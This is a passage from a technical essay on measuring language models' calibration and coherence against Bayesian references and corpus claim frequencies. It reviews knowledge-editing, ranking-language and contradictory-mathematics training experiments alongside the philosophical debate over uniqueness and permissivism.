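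In ordinary text, one would want to combine the person's own sentences with those about similar people. If q is the probability from the pooled sentences and m is the number of sentences that q counts for, the reference becomes (c + mq)/(N + m). With q = 0.51 and m = 10, seven sentences out of ten give a reference of about 0.60. The reference falls from 0.70 toward 0.51 as m increases, and someone must choose m or estimate it from how much alumni of the same school differ.

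Some researchers report a model's distance from two references instead of choosing one. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama-3.1-70B about an opponent's hand in two-player poker. One Bayesian reference used only the cards, and the other also used the opponent's actions. Over 1,084 answers, the model was closer to the card-only reference, but by only 0.014 in Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Reporting both distances shows which evidence the model seems to neglect, which a single distance cannot show.

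### Copied sentences and supplied dependencies

The counting rule treats every sentence as a new observation. Apart from the sets that Hase and colleagues discarded, this is right for the ten original sentences about a fact, because the researchers drew each one separately. Exact copies add no evidence, so counting them would be wrong, and the size of the corpus suggests that each sentence appears about five times.

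With two candidates, counting every copy hardly changes the reference for a seven-to-three split. With 20 candidates, it raises the reference for Lyon from 0.27 to 0.51, because the extra sentences outweigh more of the imaginary ones. Copies also make the reference harder to change. In the Arthur Green example, raising Yale to 0.95 would take 568 new sentences instead of 128. (In ordinary text, where writers copy from each other without saying so, it is much harder to know what to count.)

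Hase and colleagues also gave the Bayesian model the list of which relations depend on which, so it assumes from the start that occupation depends on education and not, for example, on place of birth. The language model had to learn this from the text, and training did little to encourage this because the model could predict almost every occupation by memorising the sentences about each person.

There are therefore two possible explanations for the 1% accuracy on downstream claims. The language model may never have learned that education and occupation are connected, in which case editing a person's education could not have changed the model's answer about their occupation. Or it may have learned the connection, but the edit changed the answer to one prompt without drawing on that connection. We could test this by leaving all sentences about some alumni's occupations out of the training data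 and asking the model to guess those occupations from the school. Hase and colleagues do not report such a test.

### How much of the error comes from the reference

Even before any edit, the average error was 0.23 to 0.24, which could come from a language model that is too confident, one that is too hesitant, or one that has learned the proportions in its corpus perfectly. For example, if a claim has a seven-to-three split and two candidates, the reference is 0.67, and a model with a credence of either 0.90 or 0.44 would have an error of 0.23. With seven candidates, a model that matched the claim frequency exactly would have the same error.

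If there are only two candidates, most of the error can't come from the prior. A model that matched the claim frequencies would have an error of 0.02 for a six-to-four split and 0.08 for ten out of ten. Most of the remaining 15 points or more would then have to come from elsewhere, presumably the language model. The distance between the language model's probabilities and the raw claim frequencies would help to show where the error comes from, since it doesn't depend on K, but Hase and colleagues don't report it.

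The measured error for downstream claims may partly reflect the pooled formula. Among the edits that should change a downstream answer, the error before editing was 0.20 to 0.21 for claims with the edited relation and 0.34 for claims with the downstream relation, both for the edited subject and for other subjects. The pooled formula could produce a difference of this kind. Suppose seven out of ten sentences about a person name the right school, 70% of the sentences about its alumni name a certain occupation, and only 5% do so at the other school. With two candidate schools, the reference for the occupation is (0.667 × 0.70) + (0.333 × 0.05), or 0.48. A language model that had learned from the sentences about the person would assign 0.70. Its error of 0.22 would come entirely from the uncertainty about the school, which those sentences could have reduced.

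Hase and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe the experiment as a demonstration of what a more formal evaluation could look like, using one artificial corpus and one standard kind of Bayesian model, and say that others could reasonably design the reference differently. A better Bayesian model might learn which relations depend on which and share evidence between similar schools, since people from Harvard and Yale may have similar occupations. They add that their small language model lacks basic logical abilities and that edits to a larger one might come closer to the reference.

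Following Bayes' theorem more closely doesn't always improve results, because the calculation can start from a bad model of the world. In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, language models often did better on tasks when they updated by a learned rule of thumb than when they followed the theorem exactly. The paper attributes this to errors in the language models' probabilistic assumptions.

Four of the researchers behind the Wikidata experiment have also questioned whether a model like theirs has beliefs to evaluate. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a false belief is defective, whatever its other benefits. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text, however, are good if they help to predict the text, even when the text is wrong. Such a model would be *arational*, meaning that it has no beliefs and so can't have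 irrational ones. Further training that rewards truthful answers could change this, but the 83-million-parameter model had none. On this view, the natural reference for that model is the claim frequency, and its distance from a rational reader is not a failure of rationality.

### Does the evidence fix one credence?

An old dispute in philosophy underlies the choice of K and of the prior. According to the *uniqueness* thesis, a body of evidence justifies exactly one credence in any claim. If so, two people who have read the same ten sentences and know nothing else should have the same credence in Lyon. *Permissivists* hold that the same evidence can justify more than one credence.

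The philosopher Roger White gave probably the best-known argument for uniqueness. If the evidence permitted both a credence of 0.3 and a credence of 0.9, reasoning carefully from it would be no better than taking a pill that gives you one of the two at random, because you would end up with a permitted credence either way. But forming opinions by taking pills is plainly irrational. It is also hard to see how somebody could keep a credence of 0.9 while admitting that 0.3 is just as reasonable on the same evidence.

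Defenders of uniqueness still need a rule for finding the one correct credence. *Objective Bayesians* look for a prior that adds no information. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the probabilities with the greatest *entropy*, defined as −Σ p log p, among all those that fit what we know. He argued that any other choice would assume information we do not have. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are as even as possible. If we know nothing about three cities, each gets 1/3. If we know only that Lyon has a probability of 0.7, the other two get 0.15 each.

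However, we can be even-handed in several incompatible ways. Lyon starts with a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "Lyon" and "somewhere else", but 1/1,000 if we list 1,000 cities. The Wikidata reference is sensitive to K for the same reason.

It arises even when everybody agrees on the candidates. Suppose Lyon and Paris are the only two, and we give every possible sequence of eleven sentences the same probability. This distribution has the greatest entropy, but it makes learning impossible. After seven sentences for Lyon and three for Paris, the eleventh is still equally likely to name either city. Hase and colleagues instead made every possible *share* of sentences for Lyon equally plausible, which gives Lyon a probability of 0.67. Statisticians have proposed other priors for a state of ignorance, which give 0.68 (with half an imaginary observation for each city) or 0.70 (with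 none).

Permissivists take this as evidence that no neutral rule exists. They argue that how quickly to generalise from ten sentences depends partly on standards, and that a cautious reader and a bold one can both be rational. Miriam Schoenfield and others reply to White that such readers differ from somebody who takes a random pill, because each reader considers their own standards the most likely to lead to accurate beliefs and so has no reason to switch. Defenders of uniqueness can answer that a rule may exist even though nobody has found it, and that some priors are clearly worse than others, such as one that treats "carpenter" as a possible place of birth.

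The usual argument for Bayesian reasoning, as Hase and colleagues summarise it, is that people who reason this way can systematically outperform others in prediction games such as betting. This is a reason to have coherent credences and to update them by Bayes' theorem. But two readers with different priors can both do so, and before the results are in, the argument gives neither of them a reason to change priors.

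Hase and colleagues recommend measuring a language model's background beliefs before judging its response to new evidence, because a surprising response may be reasonable given unusual background beliefs. They did not do this in the Wikidata experiment, where the Bayesian model has a uniform prior and the language model has whatever tendencies its design and training gave it. A permissivist could object that the two models just started with different priors.

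This objection has limits because, with two candidates and a seven-to-three split, all the priors just mentioned that learn from the sentences give Lyon a probability between 0.67 and 0.70. A reader would need a prior equivalent to 20 earlier sentences for Lyon and none for Paris to reach 0.90. Someone with independent information about the person might have such a prior, but a model trained only on this corpus has no obvious source for it. An evaluator who accepts permissivism can therefore replace the single reference with a range and count only the prediction's distance from the nearest end, which is 20 percentage points for a prediction of 0.90.

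More text also brings readers with different priors closer together, but it does less to resolve disagreements about structure. If we multiply all the text about Arthur Green by a thousand, the printed formula for "architect" approaches (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.52, while the estimate from counting sentences about his own occupation approaches 0.70.

Some tests avoid having to choose a prior by using the language model's own. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues measure a model's credences before and after it sees some evidence, and how probable it considers that evidence under each hypothesis. They then compare the change in its credences with the change that Bayes' theorem requires. They report that larger models update more consistently with the theorem. However, their score is a correlation, so a model that always changed its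 credences by half the required amount could still get a perfect score.

*AGM-Bench* tests language models without using probabilities. It uses the rules of AGM, a 1985 theory of belief revision in which one either believes a claim or does not. For example, one rule requires someone who accepts a new claim to then believe it. These rules need no prior, but they can't determine whether a credence of 0.51 that Arthur Green is an architect should fall to 0.135 or to 0.3.

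## When claim frequencies cannot come from one distribution

In the Wikidata corpus, the answers to different questions are logically independent, so their reference probabilities can never conflict. But many real claims are logically connected. For example, if Warsaw is north of Berlin and Berlin is north of Paris, then Warsaw is north of Paris. In 2021, the language model XLM-RoBERTa gave contradictory answers, placing Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw.

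*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) gives this example and suggests that the training text may partly explain such mistakes. Each writer of that text may be consistent, but a model that learns how often each sentence occurs combines their views one sentence at a time, and the combined views may be inconsistent. Anyone who gets reference probabilities by counting sentences faces the same problem. If the counts are incoherent, no rational reader could adopt them as credences.

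### A language of rankings

Betz and Richardson tested their explanation with an artificial language in which every sentence ranks two objects. The language has names for 200 objects and two relation symbols, which we can read as "before" and "after". Four rules determine what follows from what:

- No object comes before itself.
- If a comes before b, then b does not come before a.
- If a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c.
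- "a before b" is equivalent to "b after a".

The language has no words for "and", "or" and "not", so every sentence is an atomic claim. Because ties are impossible, "a after b" serves as the negation of "a before b".

Simulated authors write the texts. Each author ranks some of the objects and writes only what follows from that ranking, often as a short argument such as "a before b, b before c, a before c". The researchers varied the number of authors (5, 15 or 25), the share of objects whose order all the authors agree on (from none to 75%), and the authors' *reach*. Authors with unlimited reach compare any two objects in their ranking, while authors with a reach of 50 compare only objects fewer than 50 places apart. Five groups of authors for each of the 24 combinations produced 120 corpora of 101,000 texts each.

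They trained a separate model from scratch on each corpus, using T5, a design that learns to fill gaps in a text as well as to continue it. To measure a model's credence in "a before b", they hid the middle word and recorded the model's probability for "before".

They compared these credences with the authors' *vote ratio*. An author counts as 1 if they can assert the claim in their texts, 0 if they can assert its negation, and 0.5 if they can assert neither. The vote ratio is the average of these values over all authors. If three of five authors assert a claim, one denies it and one is silent, the ratio is 3.5/5, or 0.70. The claim frequency would be about 0.75, because it leaves out the silent author.

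Where more than two thirds of the authors could express a view, the mean squared gap between credence and vote ratio was between 0.010 and 0.024, or a typical gap of 10 to 15 points. The models roughly followed the votes, but a gap of that size is not much smaller than the 20 points of overconfidence we might want to detect. Where no author could express a view, the vote ratio is 0.5 by definition, and the models' credences were typically 34 to 44 points away from it. Some of that confidence may be justified. If one author writes "a before b" and another writes "b before c", a reader can reasonably guess that a comes before c, even if nobody compares the two.

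### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose three authors rank the same three objects in different orders.

| Author's ranking | a before b | b before c | c before a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | yes | yes | no |
| b, c, a | no | yes | yes |
| c, a, b | yes | no | yes |
| Frequency | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Two of the three authors assert each claim, but the three claims cannot all be true. Someone who believes whatever most of the authors say will therefore hold contradictory beliefs, even though each author is consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections, and proposes that a mixture of consistent rankings also explains cycles in the choices of current language models.

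The frequencies are coherent, because assigning each of the three rankings a probability of 1/3 gives every claim a probability of 2/3. The contradiction appears only when we turn these frequencies into yes-or-no beliefs.

We can therefore use the three frequencies as reference probabilities, and a model with a credence of 0.9 in each claim is 23 points too confident in each. But if an evaluator scored accuracy by counting the majority claim as the correct answer, a model would have to contradict itself to get all three answers right.

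Believing only claims with a frequency above 2/3 would prevent this contradiction, but longer cycles require a higher threshold. For example, suppose 200 objects are arranged in a circle, and 200 authors list them all in the same direction, each starting from a different object. For any two neighbours on the circle, 199 of the 200 authors list the same one earlier. Each of these 200 majority claims has a frequency of 99.5%, but they cannot all be true.

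### Frequencies that no ranking allows

In the example with three authors, each author ranked all three objects. Now suppose that a, b and c are football clubs, that "before" means "better than", and that different people write about each pair. Fans of a compare their club with b, fans of b compare theirs with c, and fans of c compare theirs with a. In each group, 90% put their own club first. The claims "a before b", "b before c" and "c before a" each have a frequency of 0.9.

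No joint distribution can produce these numbers. We can show this by listing all six possible rankings and counting how many of the three claims are true in each.

| Ranking | a before b | b before c | c before a | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

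Whatever probabilities we give the rankings, the three claims' probabilities add up to the average number of true claims. This average cannot exceed 2, because no ranking makes more than two of them true. The fans' frequencies add up to 2.7. (The sum can't be below 1 either, and any three probabilities that add up to between 1 and 2 are coherent.)

*Logical Bell Inequalities* contains a short proof for any number of claims. The probability that at least one of N claims is false is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. If the claims cannot all be true, at least one is certainly false, so this sum must be at least 1. It follows that

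p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N ≤ N − 1.

*Logical Bell Inequalities* (2012) takes its name from physics, where inequalities of this kind limit the results that certain theories allow. *Spooky Action at No Distance* (2016) points out that such limits always hold when all measurements come from a single sample. The fans, however, form three samples. If every fan had ranked all three clubs, the frequencies would necessarily have been coherent, however biased each fan was.

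Frequencies can also be incoherent when the majority claims are consistent. Suppose "a before b" and "b before c" each have a frequency of 0.9, and "a before c" has 0.6. The majorities all fit the ranking a, b, c. But "c before a" has a frequency of 0.4, so its sum with the first two is 2.2, and one distribution allows at most 2. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) notes that neither condition, consistent majorities or coherent frequencies, implies the other. In *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), only one of ten Llama models violated both.

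Small samples can break the inequality by chance. If each of the three claims has a true probability of 2/3 and we count ten independent sentences about each pair, the observed frequencies will add up to more than 2 about 43% of the time. A total of 2.7 or more would occur by chance at most about once in 300 times, whatever coherent probabilities lay behind the sentences. Researchers who test people's choices face the same difficulty. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, each frequency came from only 15 choices, and where the frequencies broke the inequality, the researchers followed up with specialised statistical software.

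The vote ratio can be incoherent even when all the authors agree. Suppose every author has a reach of 50 and puts a in first place, b in 31st and c in 61st. They all assert "a before b" and "b before c", so each of these claims gets a vote ratio of 1. But a and c are 60 places apart, so nobody compares them, and "c before a" gets 0.5. The three ratios add up to 2.5, while coherent probabilities would add up to at most 2. With unlimited reach, vote ratios are always coherent. Some of the inconsistencies in this experiment may therefore come from counting an author who doesn't compare two items as half a vote for each order, rather than from disagreement between authors. Claim frequencies avoid this mistake, but they provide no number for a and c, even though their order follows from what every author wrote.

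### The general condition

Claims can be connected in ways other than rankings. *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (2020) describes how the nineteenth-century logician George Boole asked the general question of what the logical relations between events imply about their probabilities. Boole called the resulting equations and inequalities "conditions of possible experience".

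A simple procedure answers the question in principle. List every possible world, meaning every combination of true and false that logic allows for the claims. Numbers p₁, …, p_n are coherent if we can give each world w a weight π_w of at least 0, so that the weights add up to 1 and, for every claim i,

p_i = the sum of π_w over all worlds w in which claim i is true.

Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether such weights exist *probabilistic satisfiability*. Geometrically, each world is a point whose coordinates are 0 or 1, like the rows of the table above, and the coherent sets of numbers are the weighted averages of these points.

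The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti expressed the condition in terms of betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true, and a person considers their credence in the claim, in dollars, a fair price for the ticket. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in each of the three football claims would pay $2.70 for a ticket on each. At most two tickets can win, so they lose at least 70 cents whichever ranking is correct. De Finetti showed that a set of credences is coherent exactly when no combination of such bets guarantees a loss.

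### What training on their own output did to the models

A coherence test compares a model's credences with one another, so it needs no outside reference. However, a model can pass it with credences unrelated to the corpus.

Betz and Richardson tested sets of three claims that cannot all be true. They counted a violation whenever the two lowest credences added up to more than 1. Some models violated this rule in about one in five cases. Models tended to break the rule more often when the vote ratios in their training corpora did, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that the models' inconsistencies come from combining the corpus authors' views sentence by sentence. The correlation supports this, but differences in the vote ratios account for only about 29% of the variation between models.

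Their rule is also stricter than coherence. They give credences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 as an example of a violation, because 0.5 and 0.7 add up to 1.2. But the three credences add up to exactly 2, so they are coherent. We get them by giving the rankings (b, c, a), (c, a, b) and (a, b, c) probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Every set that exceeds the limit of 2 breaks the rule, but so do coherent majority cycles such as 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3. The violation rate is therefore an upper bound on how often the models exceeded the limit.

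The researchers then trained the models on their own output for 600 steps. At each step, they gave a model 200 prompts made of sentences in which it had high credence, and had it write five continuations of each. They kept the sentences from the texts that the model rated most probable, hid the relation symbols and trained the model to fill them in. For models trained on the texts of 15 authors with a reach of 50 and very different rankings, the violation rate fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the original corpus did not lower the rate comparably.

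The proposed explanation is that the models had learned to write arguments. When a model writes a text that starts with "a before b" and "b before c", it often continues with "a before c", even if it had a low credence in that sentence on its own. Training on the text then raises this credence. This could be especially useful where each author covers only a limited range of claims, because the model adds consequences that nobody wrote down.

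In a follow-up with 60 corpora by groups of 15 authors, Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), added tests based on the rules of probability. To measure a model's credence in A given B, they put sentence B in front of the gap. They checked four rules:

- The credence in A given A is 1.
- The credences in A and in its negation add up to 1.
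- The order of the sentences in front of the gap makes no difference.
- The credence in A given B, times the credence in B, equals the credence in B given A, times the credence in A.

The models at first did badly on the rules about order and multiplication, but training on their own output improved their results on both. They satisfied the rule about negation from the start, but this is weak evidence of coherence, because "a before b" and its negation "a after b" differ only in the hidden word. Both credences therefore come from a single prediction, and they add up to 1 as soon as the model has learned that only these two words fit. No model did well on the credence in A given A, perhaps because the training texts almost never repeat a sentence.

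This study also used a new test of transitivity, which requires the credence in "a before c" to be at least the credence in "a before b" times the credence in "b before c". Some models broke this rule more than 15% of the time before the extra training. The researchers say that the rule is not a rule of probability. For example, the frequencies in the majority cycle are coherent but break it, because "a before c" has a frequency of 1/3, which is less than 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

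Next, the researchers trained the models on a sentence that contradicted something all the authors agreed on. Models that also continued to train on their own texts accepted the sentence and stayed about as coherent as before. The credences of models trained on the sentence alone became far less coherent. Hase and colleagues also edited their model by training it on a single fact, and its answers to related questions hardly changed. Generating the consequences of a new fact and training on them might help in such cases, although the models that did so here still followed Bayes' theorem only approximately.

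None of these tests measures whether the models' credences became more accurate. The rankings were random, and Betz and Richardson acknowledge that their corpora have no "ground truth". As the models trained on their own texts, their credences moved away from their starting values, and the least coherent models moved furthest. A model can therefore become more coherent while its credences match its corpus less closely.

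### Moving to the nearest coherent numbers

If claim frequencies are incoherent, we can replace them with the nearest coherent set. With squared distance, we look for the coherent numbers p₁, …, p_n that minimise

(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (p_n − q_n)²,

where q₁, …, q_n are the original frequencies. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, prove that there is always exactly one nearest set for this distance, and that numbers which are already coherent stay as they are.

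The three football frequencies add up to 2.7, which is 0.7 over the limit of 2. The smallest change that removes the excess lowers each frequency equally, by 0.233, from 0.9 to 2/3. A model with a credence of 0.9 in each claim matches the original frequencies exactly, but its credences are 23 percentage points too high by the repaired reference.

Hess and Levine also describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues that gives a reason for this change. The repaired numbers have a lower total squared error than the original ones, whichever claims are true. If two of the football claims are true, the total falls from 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.83 to 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 0.67. If only one is true, it falls from 1.63 to 1.00.

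This guarantee covers the total, not each claim. If a is better than b and b is better than c, the repair makes the numbers for these two true claims less accurate by lowering them from 0.9 to 0.67. Only the number for the false claim improves. An evaluator checking a model's credence in one claim can't know in advance whether the repair has improved or worsened the reference for that claim.

### What the repair leaves undecided

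Squared distance is one of many possible measures. Hess and Levine also consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities by their logarithms and gives different results depending on which set of numbers comes first. For three equal frequencies, the choice of measure makes no difference, because each method lowers them all by the same amount. The next table shows the results for frequencies of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60.

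| Method | a before b | b before c | c before a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frequencies | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Squared distance | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Divergence of repaired from original | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Divergence of original from repaired | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

A model's credence of 0.40 in "c before a" is 4 points too low according to squared distance and 9 points too high according to the first of the two divergences. Predd and colleagues' theorem doesn't determine which distance to use, because it covers a family of distances, each with its own way of scoring errors.

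We also have to decide how much weight to give each frequency. If "a before b" rests on 1,000 sentences and each of the other two claims on ten, it seems wrong to lower all three equally. We can instead choose the coherent numbers that minimize the divergence of the original numbers from the repaired ones, weighting each claim by its number of sentences. Hess and Levine show that this gives the coherent numbers that make the observed counts most probable if every sentence is an independent observation. Frequencies of 0.9 for all three claims then become 0.90, 0.55 and 0.55. But if most of the 1,000 sentences are copies of one article, "a before b" should get much less weight, which moves the result back towards 2/3 for each claim.

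Whatever the weights, the repair changes the frequencies only as much as coherence requires. The repaired football probabilities add up to exactly 2, which is possible only if every ranking with fewer than two true claims has a probability of zero. The ranking c, b, a therefore has a probability of zero, although no fan wrote anything that would rule it out. A rational reader would hardly be so sure. Somebody who thinks that fans praise their own club regardless of its quality would learn nothing from the texts and might have a credence of 0.5 in each claim. Credences of 0.5 are just as coherent as credences of 2/3, and we can't determine from the frequencies which are nearer the truth.

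The conflict can also arise because the sentences are about different things. If one group of fans compares clubs by trophies, another by this season's results and the third by attendance, all three majorities could be right. The repair would then mix answers to three different questions, and the resulting numbers would not be valid for any of them.

### The cost of checking many claims

Three objects have only six possible rankings. Ten have 3,628,800, and the number of rankings of 200 objects has 375 digits, so nobody can list them all. Checking the inequality for every set of three objects is still easy, since 200 objects form only about 1.3 million such sets. But Song and colleagues explain that these checks guarantee coherence only for up to five objects. With six or more, the numbers can satisfy the inequality for every set of three and still be incoherent.

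Other kinds of claims have the same problem, because n claims can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. If the numbers are coherent, some set of at most n + 1 worlds can produce them, but finding those worlds can be very hard. Probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

Researchers therefore test samples or small groups of claims. Betz and Richardson calculated their probability checks from 1,024 random cases at a time, and describe them as practical substitutes for the distance to the nearest coherent credences. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures a distance to coherence for 12 recent language models, but for only two claims at a time. Pairwise checks miss conflicts that appear only among three or more claims, such as the conflict among the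 three football frequencies, any two of which are coherent together.

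## Training on contradictory texts in known proportions

An experimenter who writes contradictory claims into a training corpus in fixed proportions knows how often each claim appears without counting, and can measure how far the trained model's credences are from those frequencies.

Krestnikov (2026) ran this experiment with school mathematics in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, both written out step by step. For example, the correct solution for simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x might end with 2x + 15, and the wrong one with 2x + 11.

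In one version of the corpus, a program picks an error for each problem at random from those it can make, 12 on average. In another version, the errors follow a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which turns the example into 2x + 5. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters from scratch, four times for each size and version.

A model that reproduces the claim frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5. It may give the other 0.5 to the one error it has read, or spread it over all 12 errors the program could have made. The problem doesn't indicate which of the two texts will follow, so 0.5 is also the best possible prediction.

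### One wrong answer or all of them

Researchers usually test such models by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one. By this test, the largest model seemed to strongly favour correct solutions. The correct solution received 77.6% of the combined probability that the model gave to it and to the error in the corpus. The correct solution also had the higher average probability per token in 87.4% of problems.

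But a model can get results like these even if it gives correct solutions no more total probability than wrong ones. Suppose it has learned only that half of all solutions are correct and the other half contain one of 12 equally common errors. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and splits the other 0.5 among the 12 errors, so each gets about 0.04. In a comparison with any one error, the correct solution is always more probable, with 12/13 (92%) of the pair's total probability.

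Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all N errors that the program could have made in a problem:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error N)).

A model that reproduces the claim frequencies has a share of exactly 0.5, however it divides the other half among the errors. The 86-million-parameter model had a share of 59.0%. If we treat the averages as describing one typical problem, the correct solution gets 59 points, the error in the corpus gets about 17, and the errors the model has never read get about 24 together. The correct solution's share is 77.6% if we count only the error in the corpus, and 59.0% if we count all the errors. The model's credence is therefore 9 points above the claim frequency, rather than the 28 points we get by counting only the error in the corpus.

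| Parameters | Random errors: correct against one error | Random errors: correct against all errors | One false rule | One false rule, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Another experiment shows how much the number of possible errors can distort the single comparison. Krestnikov trained the smallest model on corpora with one to ten false rules per type of problem, choosing a rule at random for each problem. The correct solution won 47% of the comparisons with one rule and 79% with two, but its share of the total probability stayed at 48%. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, Krestnikov used this jump as the main evidence that training favours whichever set of answers is easier to compress,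 but withdrew that argument in the revised version.

The three smaller models have shares below 50% for random errors, which may be because they are bad at arithmetic rather than because they favour wrong solutions. Small models give some probability to solutions that never occur. On a related corpus with no errors, the correct solution had a share of 99.7% in the largest model and only 64.1% in the smallest.

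The largest model also had a share of 59.4% on a second corpus with a different set of possible errors. But on new problems its share was 45.5%, counting only solutions of equal length. More recently designed models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters reached 54% to 57% on new problems. The corpus doesn't answer these problems, so they have no claim frequency of their own. The 50% used for comparison is the proportion of correct solutions among similar problems, so it depends on the choice of reference class.

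Krestnikov also varied the proportions. With two random errors for every correct solution, the claim frequency is 33.3%, and the largest model's share was 44.9%. With four errors, the frequency is 20%, and the share was 36.1%. When the solutions have equal length, the gaps between share and frequency shrink from 12 and 16 points to 8 and 11. The model's credence therefore falls as correct solutions become rarer, but it stays above their frequency.

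### Errors that follow a rule

A consistent false rule produces only one wrong solution per problem, so the number of errors can't distort the comparison. With such a rule, the models reproduced the claim frequency almost exactly. Their shares were slightly below 50%, mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter and shorter texts tend to get more probability. With solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3% for the largest of the four models and between 49% and 51% for the models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

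The result was similar for ordinary text. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, for example turning every "France" into "Japan". Models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs favoured the original in 46% to 49% of pairs.

When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the smallest model favoured the false one in 72% of problems, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. These figures show that the model follows the majority, but they don't measure its credences, because a model with a credence of exactly 0.6 in every false solution would favour that solution in 100% of problems.

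Models sometimes favor correct solutions even over ones that follow a consistent false rule. One such rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem, always by the same amount, and left the later steps correct. With this rule, the correct solution's share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

The last experiment kept the list of possible errors fixed and varied how easily a model could learn which error to expect. The wrong solution added one of ten fixed numbers to a product, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which one. On new problems, the correct solution's share was 43% to 45% in every model with at least 418 million parameters, compared with 54% to 57% with random errors. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share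 was 48% to 49%.

Correct answers thus seem to lose their advantage when errors are predictable. But in the 474-million-parameter model, the correct solution still got 65% of the probability when compared with only the predicted error. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the lower share could be partly due to weaker arithmetic.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on contradictory facts that could not be calculated from a rule. Each of 1,000 invented people had two biographies, which differed in one fact, such as the person's university. The entropy of the model's predictions fell through most of its 48 layers, then rose towards 1 in the last eight. If entropy was measured in bits, this result would fit a model that reproduces the frequencies, because an even split between two universities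 has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A similar model trained on only one biography of each person became almost certain by the last layer.

Whether a model should reproduce the frequencies depends on what we take its credence to be about. If it is about which solution the next text will contain, Krestnikov's 59.0% is off by 9 percentage points. If it is about which solution is mathematically correct, the correct one should get a credence of 1, and 59.0% is far too low. Even a reader who had never learned mathematics could find evidence for the correct solutions in the corpus with random errors, because only those solutions fit a common set of rules. This evidence is much weaker when the wrong solutions also follow a consistent rule.

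### Documents that are right or wrong throughout

Ordinary documents often contain clues about their reliability. If a page gives the wrong capital of France, we should be more cautious about its other claims. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a language model can use such clues to predict text.

Each of their artificial texts names a subject and an attribute, then another subject and attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, the text is reliable and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. In one of their models, ρ is 0.8 and there are 20 possible attributes. The correct attribute then appears with frequency 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81, because a random choice is correct 1 time in 20.

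A reader who already knows the capital of France can improve on the probability of 0.81 for Churchill's nationality. If the text gives the wrong capital, it must be unreliable, and the probability that it gives the correct nationality is only 1/20. If it gives the correct capital, it is reliable with probability 0.8/0.81, or about 0.988, and the probability that it gives the correct nationality is also about 0.988.

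| First attribute | Share of texts | Claim frequency for the second | Prediction that uses reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81% | 0.81 | 0.988 |
| Wrong | 19% | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Measured against the claim frequency, the reader is 18 points too confident after a correct first attribute and 76 points too hesitant after a wrong one. But these predictions still average 0.81, and they are much better. We score each prediction by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the attribute that came next, so lower is better. Always predicting from the claim frequency scores 1.51 bits on average, while using reliability scores 0.94.

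Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, as the number of possible attributes grows, the benefit of knowing whether a text is reliable approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The benefit is greatest, at 1 bit, when half the texts are reliable. When 99% are reliable, it is only 0.08 bits.

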